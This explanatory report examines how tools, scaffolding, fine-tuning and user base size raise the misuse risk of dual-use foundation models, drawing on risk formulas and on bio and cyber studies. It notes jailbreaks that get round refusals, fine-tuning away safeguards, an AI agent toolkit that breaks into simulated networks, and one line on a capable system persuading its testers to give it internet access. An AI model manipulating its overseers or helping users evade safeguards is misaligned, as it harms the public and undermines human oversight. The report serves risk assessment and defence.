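# How tool access, post-training enhancement and the number of users affect the misuse risk of dual-use foundation models

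## What affordances are and how they differ from capability

In AI safety, an affordance is a resource or opportunity in a model's environment that determines which of its abilities can take effect. Examples include internet access and tools for running code. In the broadest sense, a large user base is also an affordance. Affordances matter for misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, because the same model can be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

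Suppose a company trains a language model that can describe how to break into computer networks, and never changes its weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model) afterward. At first a dozen employees use the model on a machine with no internet connection, so it cannot look up which software a particular hospital runs. The company then connects it to a web browser. Now the model can find that out, read the latest notices of security flaws and, if the browser lets it fill in forms, act on other people's websites. Finally the company opens the service to the public, and ten million people sign up. If one person in a million wants to attack a hospital, about ten of the new users do, while the dozen employees most likely included no one who did.

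### Dual-use models and misuse risk

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave general-purpose models that raise this worry an official name in the United States, "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, defined them as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, so that nobody has to label examples by hand). They must have at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights) and apply across a wide range of contexts. Each must also be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts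 to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this definition in its voluntary guidelines for developers, but it can be difficult to apply. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on NIST's first draft in a paper with the same title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models of the required size, and thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks. They also warned that a developer might not be able to tell what "high levels of performance" meant.

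President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduced a different category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Biological and chemical weapons are not a factor in that designation and the benchmark is secret, so the older definition is still more useful for open discussion.

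The phrase "could be easily modified" in Biden's order covers models that become dangerous only after someone adds to them. The order also kept a model in the category even if its developer released it with technical safeguards. Membership therefore depends on what a model could do after modest work and without its safeguards, so it does not measure how risky a given release is.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second draft, 2025) defines misuse risk as the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm, where risk combines the probability of the harm with its magnitude. Both depend not only on the model but also on who the attackers are, what goals and resources they have, which applications contain the model, and how well society defends itself. The guidelines cover only marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what the same people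 could do without it. A professional laboratory that can already synthesise a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot's advice on the subject. A lone amateur might gain more, or might still fail for lack of equipment.

Because the answer varies so much from one attacker to another, evaluators use threat profiles. A threat profile names an actor, the harm that actor seeks, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and the places in the chain where the model would help. NIST notes that a single capability can belong to several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws for different purposes. Models usually help with only some of the tasks in a chain, and the rest may require materials, premises or physical skill. Evaluators therefore also have to judge an affordance's value task by task. For example, a browser helps an attacker map a hospital's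 network but is no use for keeping a cell culture alive overnight.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, provides terms for separating what an AI system can do from the circumstances in which it operates. They worked at Apollo Research, a London organisation that set out to audit AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The paper analyses the whole AI system, which includes the model, the prompts that its operator sets in advance and any database from which it retrieves text. It does so because a model with no skill at cyberattacks by itself may acquire some when its operator pastes the manual for a hacking tool into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything a user types.

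They distinguish three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit under any imaginable set of affordances, whether or not it has any way of getting them.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

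A system without an internet connection may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but it lacks the contextual capability because it can't browse without a connection. In an extreme case, a trained chatbot stored on a disk that nobody has loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but no contextual capability at all.

Six-digit addition is an example of a reachable capability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, so the task is outside its contextual capabilities. With a browser, it can find an online calculator and get the sum right, without anyone teaching it arithmetic.

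Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. A new affordance enlarges the first two sets but not the third, because absolute capabilities by definition already cover every possible set of affordances. This terminology is slightly odd. On this scheme, GPT-4 had the ability to do the sum all along, because it gets the right answer with a calculator, but anyone who watched it get the sum wrong would say that it lacked the ability.

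An absolute capability is thus an upper limit that no single test can establish. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot conclusively show that one is absent. An evaluator who questions a model without tools has measured only its contextual capabilities in that setting at that time. Misuse widens the gap between what was tested and what the model can do in use, because the model does not have to find a missing affordance itself. Its users can supply new software after release and can experiment for as long as they like.

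Propensity, a system's tendency to show one behaviour rather than another, is distinct from both affordances and capability. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, usually refused requests for harmful material. When users "jailbroke" it by wording their prompts to get round the refusals, it produced the material, so it already had the capability.

### What determines a system's affordances

According to Sharkey and colleagues, a system's affordances depend on how widely it has spread, what equipment it has for acting, how its training works, and what guardrails surround it.

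They define a system's "extent of distribution" as the number of people it interacts with and how deeply it has become part of other systems. It increases suddenly when the system is launched publicly or its weights are published or stolen. They therefore recommend expanding access in stages, with an audit before each one. Their example is a system that can teach people to build biological weapons. While only a few trusted researchers have the system, they can find the problem, but once anyone can download it, malicious users can act on what it teaches.

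A system's affordances depend partly on its tools, which include robot arms, code interpreters, browsers, plug-ins and the software that links one model to another. They also depend on how it is trained. Some systems learn "online", from data that their own interactions with the world produce, so a chatbot that learns from live conversations has the opportunity to influence real people before its formal release. A system trained offline, on a fixed body of text, has almost nothing to act on during training. Its absolute capabilities can grow enormously while its contextual capabilities amount to predicting the next batch of text. Guardrails remove affordances. They include filters on the system's inputs or outputs and rules that it must ask a human before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts copies of itself.

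In this framework, capabilities and affordances vary independently, and the need for auditing rises with both. The framework acknowledges that the two are no longer independent in very capable systems. Such systems are worth stealing, and a thief can give them affordances that the developer never approved. A strong enough system might also persuade its testers to give it internet access, even if its only contact with the outside were a single text terminal. Having few affordances now is therefore only weak reassurance about the risk from such a system.

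### Where tools, enhancements and users fit

Tool access is the simplest case. It makes more of what the model could do possible in practice without changing the weights. The number of users doesn't change the weights either, but sources differ on whether it counts as an affordance. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists release to the public and open-sourcing as changes in affordances, along with internet access and tools. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives only system components, such as external tools and scaffolding, as examples in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*. The response asks for tests of a system's capabilities both in absolute terms and conditional on those components.

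From here on, this report uses "affordance" in the wide sense, which includes the user base. Opening a model to the public changes its risk just as surely as giving it a browser does, and an assessment that covers only components will miss that change. Some harms, such as influencing a large population at once, also exist only at scale. The narrower usage still has some merit, because a tool changes what the system can do for one person in one session, and an evaluator can test that. Another million customers change nothing in that session, but they change how many sessions there are and what sort of people take part, which no laboratory test will detect.

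A post-training enhancement is anything that improves a model after its main training run. Researchers sometimes express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Enhancements include tools and the techniques below, which differ in what they alter.

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and work through many steps. In one design, Tree of Thought, one copy of a model proposes several next steps, a second copy rates them, and the program pursues only the most promising. Scaffolding changes the system without changing the model's weights. Sharkey and colleagues treat the scaffolding program as an affordance and the prompts inside it as part of the system, so new prompts can alter absolute capabilities even with fixed weights. This distinction is hard to apply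 in practice, because a browser normally comes with instructions that teach the model to use it, so installing one changes both the affordances and the system.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. More inference compute allows longer chains of reasoning or more attempts at the same problem, again without changing the model's weights.

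Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new data, usually to suit it to a particular job. It can add to the model's absolute capabilities or alter propensities such as refusing requests. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the computation spent on its original training. They would therefore base the amount of auditing a round of fine-tuning needs on the likely gain in capability, regardless of the round's size.

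Elicitation is an evaluator's attempt to get the best performance a model can reach, using prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or anything else that helps. The aim is to bring the test result closer to the model's upper limit, which no test can establish. NIST asks evaluators to allow for cases where an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did. The elicitation gap is how far an evaluator's result falls short of what a capable user could obtain later.

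Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse. Refusal training changes a model's propensities, and classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, block some of what it would otherwise deliver. Identity checks and account bans limit who can use the model. NIST says safeguards are often brittle, because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when someone rephrases it.

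Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify them. Users can then choose the model's tools and scaffolding, and can fine-tune away its refusals without being screened or risking the loss of an account. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot practically withdraw the release.

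## Risk models: how the factors combine in an estimate

A risk model splits the path from a released AI system to a death or a financial loss into factors, assigns each factor a number, and multiplies the numbers. Without such a model, it is hard to tell whether giving the system a browser, weakening its filter or adding ten million users would raise the risk most, because each change alters the effect of the others.

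### Building the estimate

Take one kind of harm, one year, and one class of actor, such as people with a science degree but no laboratory training. The estimate for that class needs five numbers:

- N, the number of people in the class who have access to the model
- m, the share of them who attempt the harm
- g, the chance that someone who attempts it gets past the safeguards
- s, the chance that the attempt then succeeds, given the model's capability and affordances
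- D, the damage that a success does

Multiplying the five gives the expected harm from the class, and adding up the classes gives the total:

Expected harm = sum over classes of (N × m × g × s × D)

Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as ten deaths. Estimates have to treat classes of users separately because skill and intent are unevenly distributed. A few trained specialists can account for more of the expected harm than millions of people without the relevant skills.

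Marginal risk is this total minus the harm that the same people would do without the model. Without it, they have no model safeguards to get past, but their chance of success drops to s₀. Someone whom the safeguards stop may still go ahead with a search engine and a textbook, so stopping that person only returns the risk to what it would be without the model. If the model changes neither the number of people who try nor the damage they do, the marginal harm from a class is N × m × g × (s − s₀) × D. This is close to zero for a professional laboratory, because its s and s₀ are nearly equal. For an amateur who has no chance without the model, s₀ is zero and the marginal harm is N × m × g × s × D.

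Often the model does change who attempts misuse. NIST notes that models can enable more people to take part in malicious activity and provide new methods of doing harm, as well as make existing attackers more effective. When a model adds people or methods, m or D also differs between the two totals, and the evaluator has to calculate both totals in full.

Different affordances change different factors in the formula. Tools, scaffolding and extra inference compute mostly raise s. Fine-tuning can also raise s, and it raises g if it removes refusals. A public launch raises N. Publishing the weights raises N further and pushes g close to 1. Some tools also increase D, such as a script that attacks a thousand companies instead of one. Since the factors multiply, tripling both s and N makes the risk nine times as large. For the same reason, a tool adds no risk from people who cannot get the physical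 materials.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A model has 100 million users, and one in a million of them wants to carry out a catastrophic attack, which makes 100 attackers. Each has a 0.1% chance, p, of getting past the safeguards and succeeding, where p is g × s in the formula above.

For a catastrophe, most people want to know how likely it is to happen at all. One attacker fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n attackers fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

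P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 attackers and p = 0.1%, this comes to 9.5%.

Now the developer gives the model tools that raise p to 0.3%, and the probability rises to 26%. The tools also make the model easier to use, which attracts 900 less skilled malicious users who each have a 0.01% chance. The chance that everyone fails is now 0.997^100 × 0.9999^900, so the probability of at least one success is 32%. Alarmed, the developer cuts access to one million users. At the original rate of one in a million, a single skilled attacker remains and the probability is 0.3%. (It would be 0.4% if nine of the less skilled ones also remained.)

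| Situation | Attackers | Chance for each | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 100 million users | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Tools added | 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Less skilled attackers join | 100 + 900 | 0.3% and 0.01% | 0.39 | 32% |
| Access cut to 1 million users | 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The less skilled newcomers make up nine-tenths of the attackers in the third row but account for less than a quarter of the average number of successes. When that average is well below one, the chance of at least one success is roughly equal to it, so tripling p has almost the same effect as tripling the number of attackers. So a developer who would think hard before tripling its user base has just as much reason to think hard before adding a tool that triples the chance of success.

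All of these figures are total risks. If each of the original 100 attackers had a 0.02% chance of success without the model, the total risk without it would be 2%. The marginal risk is then about 7.5 percentage points for the model alone and 24 with tools.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers may all use the same jailbreak once someone posts it, or follow the same mistaken instructions from the same model. Suppose that the 100 attackers with tools all depend on one jailbreak, which has a 10% chance of appearing this year. If it appears, each attacker has a 3% chance of success, and if it doesn't, none can succeed. The average chance per attacker is still 0.3%, but the probability of at least one success drops from 26% to 9.5%. Expected harm is unchanged because the years with any successes have about three on average. Attackers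 can also learn from one another, and if the first success teaches others how to do it, the formula underestimates the risk of later attacks.

The assumption of a constant malicious share seems least plausible in the last row of the table, because the effect of restricting access depends heavily on how the developer chooses who stays. Cutting the user base by 99% removes 99% of the attackers only if attackers are no more determined to get access than other users. If the developer keeps the million customers who pay most or sign up fastest, determined attackers may well be among them. In the extreme case, all 100 stay and the risk is still 26%. If the developer instead admits only people whose identity and employer it has checked, the malicious share could be far below one in a million, and the risk below 0.3%.

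Attackers who lose access may also switch to another model. Suppose all 99 of them move to a rival's open-weight model that gives each a 0.1% chance of success. The probability that at least one attacker succeeds with either model is then 9.7%. The developer can truthfully report a 0.3% risk from its own model, while the public faces a risk about thirty times as large. The restriction still lowers the public's risk from 26%, because the rival model is weaker, but this benefit lasts only until an equally capable model is freely available.

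### One success or many

A single successful attack can cause a catastrophe, whereas the harm from fraud adds up over many victims. If 1,000 fraudsters each take $500 from 20 victims a year, the total loss is $10 million. If the developer shut out half the fraudsters, the loss would fall to $5 million, but the probability of at least one success would still be practically 100%. The expected loss is therefore the useful quantity for this kind of harm, and a safeguard that stops half the attempts is worth having.

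The same safeguard may do much less to prevent a catastrophe. If the attackers would average three successes a year, the probability of at least one is 95%, and halving the number of attackers only lowers it to 78%. Partial measures reduce the probability roughly in proportion only when the average number of successes is well below one.

The two kinds of harm also depend on different affordances. A program that sends a million tailored messages makes fraud worse even if each message is no more convincing than before, because each attempt takes less effort. An attacker who needs only one success benefits more from help with the step where such attempts usually fail. Fraud also produces thousands of cases, so a developer can release a model, monitor accounts and tighten the rules as it learns from them. It cannot do that with an engineered epidemic, because the first success it observes is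 already a disaster. Estimates made before release matter most for harms of this kind, but they also have the least evidence to support them.

### Estimates of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected the best-known estimates in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies expert prediction. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that large language models (LLMs) had passed various capability tests.

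According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year at baseline, and at 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

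The participants also considered restrictions. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert's forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also required to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaking, and companies selling synthetic DNA were required to screen their customers and orders. If the medians can be subtracted, these measures cut the risk added by AI from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, or by about nine-tenths. Restricting access to models would not account for all of this reduction, because DNA screening would also stop people who had never used a model.

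These headline figures are direct judgements of the final probability, so a reader can't tell whether an expert who said 1.5% expected more attackers or more capable ones. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Righetti (2025) of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out an explicit calculation for a narrower threat. It covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by "lone wolves", defined as groups of at most five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

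His estimate multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, their chance of making the virus in a laboratory, their chance of managing the rest of the operation undetected, the share who would actually attempt it, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. He compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI enables ten percentage points more science graduates to make an influenza virus. In the other, a panel of judges finds that AI helps people to draw up satisfactory attack plans. His central values differ sharply by class:

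| Class | People worldwide | Could make the virus, before and after | Would try each year, per million capable people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor at random from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. In the simulation, the number of people able to carry out the work rose about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom try. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He estimated they could reach 50,000 if AI also helped attackers identify viruses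 likely to cause an epidemic.

The following shares come from multiplying his rounded central values by hand, assuming that two-thirds of the PhDs and one-third of everyone else succeed at the operational side. Before the AI improvement, the PhDs account for about 70% of the risk. Afterwards, their contribution has doubled, but they account for less than 20% of the risk and the science graduates account for more than 60%. A test that measured only how much an AI helps experts would miss most of the added risk.

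Helping novices may nonetheless be harder than this arithmetic implies. Righetti used past terrorist plots, a survey, and data on diets and gym membership to estimate how long attackers persevere. He thinks about 32% of those willing to spend one month on a biological attack would spend three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. An AI that helped only people prepared to work for a year would leave most would-be attackers as unsuccessful as before. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to help those who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

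His first factor counts people worldwide, regardless of which AI they can use, and his headline figures assume no further mitigation, so the figures describe a capable model that anyone can access. A developer planning staged access would have to work out what share of each class it was admitting and how many of the attackers in that share its safeguards would stop.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave median estimates of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. Their agreement with Righetti supports his estimates less than independent agreement would, because they had read his reasoning before they answered. The FRI study isn't independent support either, because Righetti co-wrote it and used its survey in his own estimates.

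A later FRI survey provides a rare check on such judgements. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 models helped novices do laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of those with LLMs would complete the three core tasks, but about 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate group, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%.

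The error did not greatly change their view of the danger. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them left their forecast unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which novices succeeded 25% of the time with LLMs and 5% without. With this fivefold gain in novices' success, the median risk rose to 0.7%, roughly double. The formula above gives about the same increase if novices accounted for a quarter to a third of the original risk and the other factors stayed the same. The forecasters evidently believed that much of the danger came from people who were already skilled, from laboratory accidents (which the question included), or from steps that the trial didn't test.

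### Estimates of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are common enough that modellers have more past records to start from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to states conducting espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success.

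In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their public-facing software, then encrypt their data and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without useful AI:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

To get the 6.4%, they listed the steps such an attack needs, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They estimated each step's chance of success given that the previous step had worked, then multiplied the results. The figure of ten gangs also came from a chain of estimates. They assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from larger criminal operators, that 200 of those are the right size, and that 80 of those 200 attack companies of this kind. Applying published percentages for methods of extortion and entry reduced the 80 to about ten, with a plausible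 range from one to 40.

The team then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts each made about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario and revised them after a discussion. The other eight scenarios would have taken months more of expert time, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

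With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks succeed more often or do more damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of the increase. The simulated experts thought that a shortage of infrastructure and the risk of arrest would continue to limit it. In the estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

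Several of these findings rest on weak evidence. The largest increase was in phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would be a hindrance, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled down the average. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk that was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts' 90% range for yearly losses in that scenario with October 2025 AI ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

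The risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, which amounts to setting g at 1. Murray and colleagues chose this because determined attackers could still get round most safeguards, and they say that a factor for access could be added later. The models also leave out any improvement in defences. The estimates would be too high if safeguards were reliable or defences improved, and could be too low if a few attacks were exceptionally destructive, because the experts had to account for rare catastrophes within a single average.

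The estimates also depend on the tools that the benchmark testers used. The BountyBench score, for example, came from OpenAI's o3 model working inside Codex CLI, a program that lets it run commands. An attacker with better scaffolding would have a more capable system than the one tested, but the estimate would not change until someone repeated the test with that scaffolding.

### Guesses in the open

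These calculations multiply guesses, so their errors can compound. If each of five factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about twelve. If all the errors are in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 243. The share of people who would attempt an attack is especially uncertain. Righetti rates the evidence for it as low and notes that security agencies may hold private data.

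Terrorism researchers have argued about this for decades. Righetti cites two studies of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. Someone who put the chance of an epidemic attack next year at 0.1% and someone who put it at 1% would both expect no attack.

A decision to release a model involves the same guesses as a risk model, whether or not anyone writes them down. A typical company policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model passes some score on a test of dangerous capability. Whoever picks that score has implicitly estimated how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed, but nobody can check those estimates. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets specialists identify the one they dispute. For example, the ransomware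 estimate implies ransom income of about $210,000 a year for each gang member before costs, which the team could compare with what is known about criminals' earnings.

This is a good argument for publishing the inputs, but it doesn't make them accurate, and people can trust a percentage too much because it looks precise. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Comparisons between estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. If an evaluator overestimates the share of malicious users tenfold, the estimates of expected harm with and without a browser will both be ten times too high, but their ratio will still be right.

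The ratio is less reliable when the classes differ, but even a large mistake may change it only slightly. If science graduates in Righetti's estimate were as likely as PhDs to attempt an attack, both before and after the AI improvement, his rounded values would give a yearly risk of 0.5% instead of 0.2% before the improvement and almost 5% instead of 1.4% after it. The AI would multiply the risk by about nine instead of eight. Estimates like these can therefore help a developer decide which tool to withhold or which users to admit first, even when they can't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

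## Benchmark experiments with and without tools

In the formula for expected harm, tools mostly raise s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The most direct way to measure this increase is to run the same model through a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) once with a tool and once without it. Such clean comparisons are rare because new tools usually arrive together with extra attempts or other improvements, and some tests of dangerous capabilities have no condition without tools.

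### What each kind of tool adds

Web search gives a model facts it never learned, including those newer than its training data. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark built from facts no more than 90 days old. Without tools, every model scored below 2%, so nearly all their correct answers with tools came from search. With tools, they scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of finding obscure facts online. Human testers solved about as many questions on each, so the new questions were no harder. The models had evidently remembered much of the information they seemed to find on the older test.

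Code execution lets a model do exact arithmetic and test its own work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write scripts for a laboratory robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. The scripts often failed at first because of small errors, such as the wrong name for a type of plastic plate. A human assistant pasted the error message back to the model, which consistently fixed the error in one attempt. The robot then joined pieces of DNA correctly in all three trials, and sequencing confirmed the result.

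The same model had done less well in a simulated version of the task, although it could have checked its scripts in the robot manufacturer's simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check them thoroughly. In the laboratory, someone ran every script and reported every error to the model, so the feedback didn't depend on the model running its own checks.

Specialist software can perform tasks that a language model cannot. For instance, AlphaFold3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, which a language model cannot reliably do by reasoning in words. But a language model can choose the program, prepare the input and interpret the output. Until recently this took a trained biologist, so biosecurity researchers worry that language models will let many more people use such programs.

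A chatbot can explain how to do a ten-step job, but the user has to carry out every step and work out what went wrong. An agent, which is a model that controls a computer by repeatedly giving commands and reading the results, can do the steps itself. The user then needs less skill and time, and can run many jobs at once.

### Putting removed knowledge back

The effect of supplying facts to a model is easier to see when the model is known to lack them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made such models by training several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter used a list of warning terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics, and in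 one question format they did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

The team then tested whether supplying the information would undo the effect of filtering. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, a model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it when it was provided.

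This was an easy test of that ability. The researchers supplied the right passage, so the models did not have to search for it or judge sources. The researchers had also asked for questions that a non-expert could trivially answer from the abstract, so the open-book version mostly tested reading. A search tool can therefore make up for not knowing a published fact. The experiment does not show whether it can make up for not knowing a whole field, when no page answers the user's problem. It also provides little evidence about practical laboratory skill that nobody has written down.

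A different safeguard, "circuit breaking", trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful topics becomes scrambled. It held up better against supplied text, and models trained this way resisted answering correctly even when the text contained the answer. No safeguard in the study withstood an attacker who both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the dangerous text with a search engine, the model may add little, because the attacker could read the text directly. Based on their result, they also suggest that a company could keep a filtered model on its own servers and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for trusted users. The company could then grant or withhold this affordance for each user while running the same weights for everyone.

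### A better toolkit for network attacks

Tools have much larger effects when they take over work that a model does badly. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, compared two ways of connecting the same model to the same tasks. The researchers built 40 simulated organisational networks of 22 to 50 machines each. An attack counted as successful if it reached at least one critical machine or set of data.

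In the baseline condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 worked from an expert's prompt and typed individual commands. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks, the best result among the earlier systems the team tried. In the other condition, the same model chose only the general steps, while specialised programs carried them out and kept track of the results, and it succeeded in 37 of the 40. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

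Both conditions had tools, so the comparison is between a basic toolkit and a good one. The baseline systems failed largely because they performed individual tasks badly, getting between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks right, depending on the model. Low reliability at each step makes a long attack very unlikely to succeed. In a hypothetical five-step attack with no retries, the whole attack works 0.2% of the time if each step works 30% of the time, and 77% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. A toolkit that makes each step about three times as reliable can therefore make the whole attack hundreds of times more likely to succeed.

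The toolkit mattered more than model size. With it, smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in most of the networks. An evaluator who tested a small model with an ordinary command line and found it harmless could therefore badly underestimate what it would do with better software.

The 37 successes were partly due to the people who built expert practice into the toolkit. But when the team tried Caldera, an attack program with over 1,000 actions and no language model, on ten of the networks, it was largely unsuccessful. This is only weak evidence that the model's planning was essential, because Caldera differs from the toolkit in more than its lack of a language model.

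All the attacks used publicly known software flaws in simulated networks, so the success rate against a company's well-maintained network could be much lower. Singer and colleagues published their toolkit to help defenders test their own systems, but attackers can get it too. They couldn't test it with GPT-5 or the "o" series because OpenAI's safeguards prevented those models from carrying out attacks.

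### Biological design software

The effect of tools appears much smaller in *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of biological design. In each of 30 scenarios, the researchers gave 15 models a protein and a harmful goal and asked which single change to the protein would best serve that goal. They scored the answers against 187,695 existing laboratory measurements of the effects of such changes, to avoid making anything dangerous. The models first answered without tools, then could consult six design tools and revise their answers over up to four rounds.

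The risk score is the number of standard deviations by which a chosen change lies above the average measured change (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). The score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with them. The share of choices among the riskiest tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choices would land there about 10% of the time, so the models exceeded chance by roughly 11 percentage points without tools and gained another two from the tools and the extra rounds.

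Even those two points may not all be due to the tools, because a model that reconsiders its answer four times might improve without new information. The researchers ran a control condition with extra rounds but no tools, and found the results too noisy to separate the two effects. The experiment therefore doesn't support their claim that design tools significantly amplify the risk. On the other hand, they ran the models at low reasoning effort where they could, which may have lowered both scores.

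The results behind the average also vary widely. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Terra's choices outranked 12% of the measured changes without tools and 99% with them. An attacker with a particular goal cares about the result for that goal, not the average over 30. But the experiment covered 450 combinations of model and scenario, and the most extreme result among that many is probably partly due to luck.

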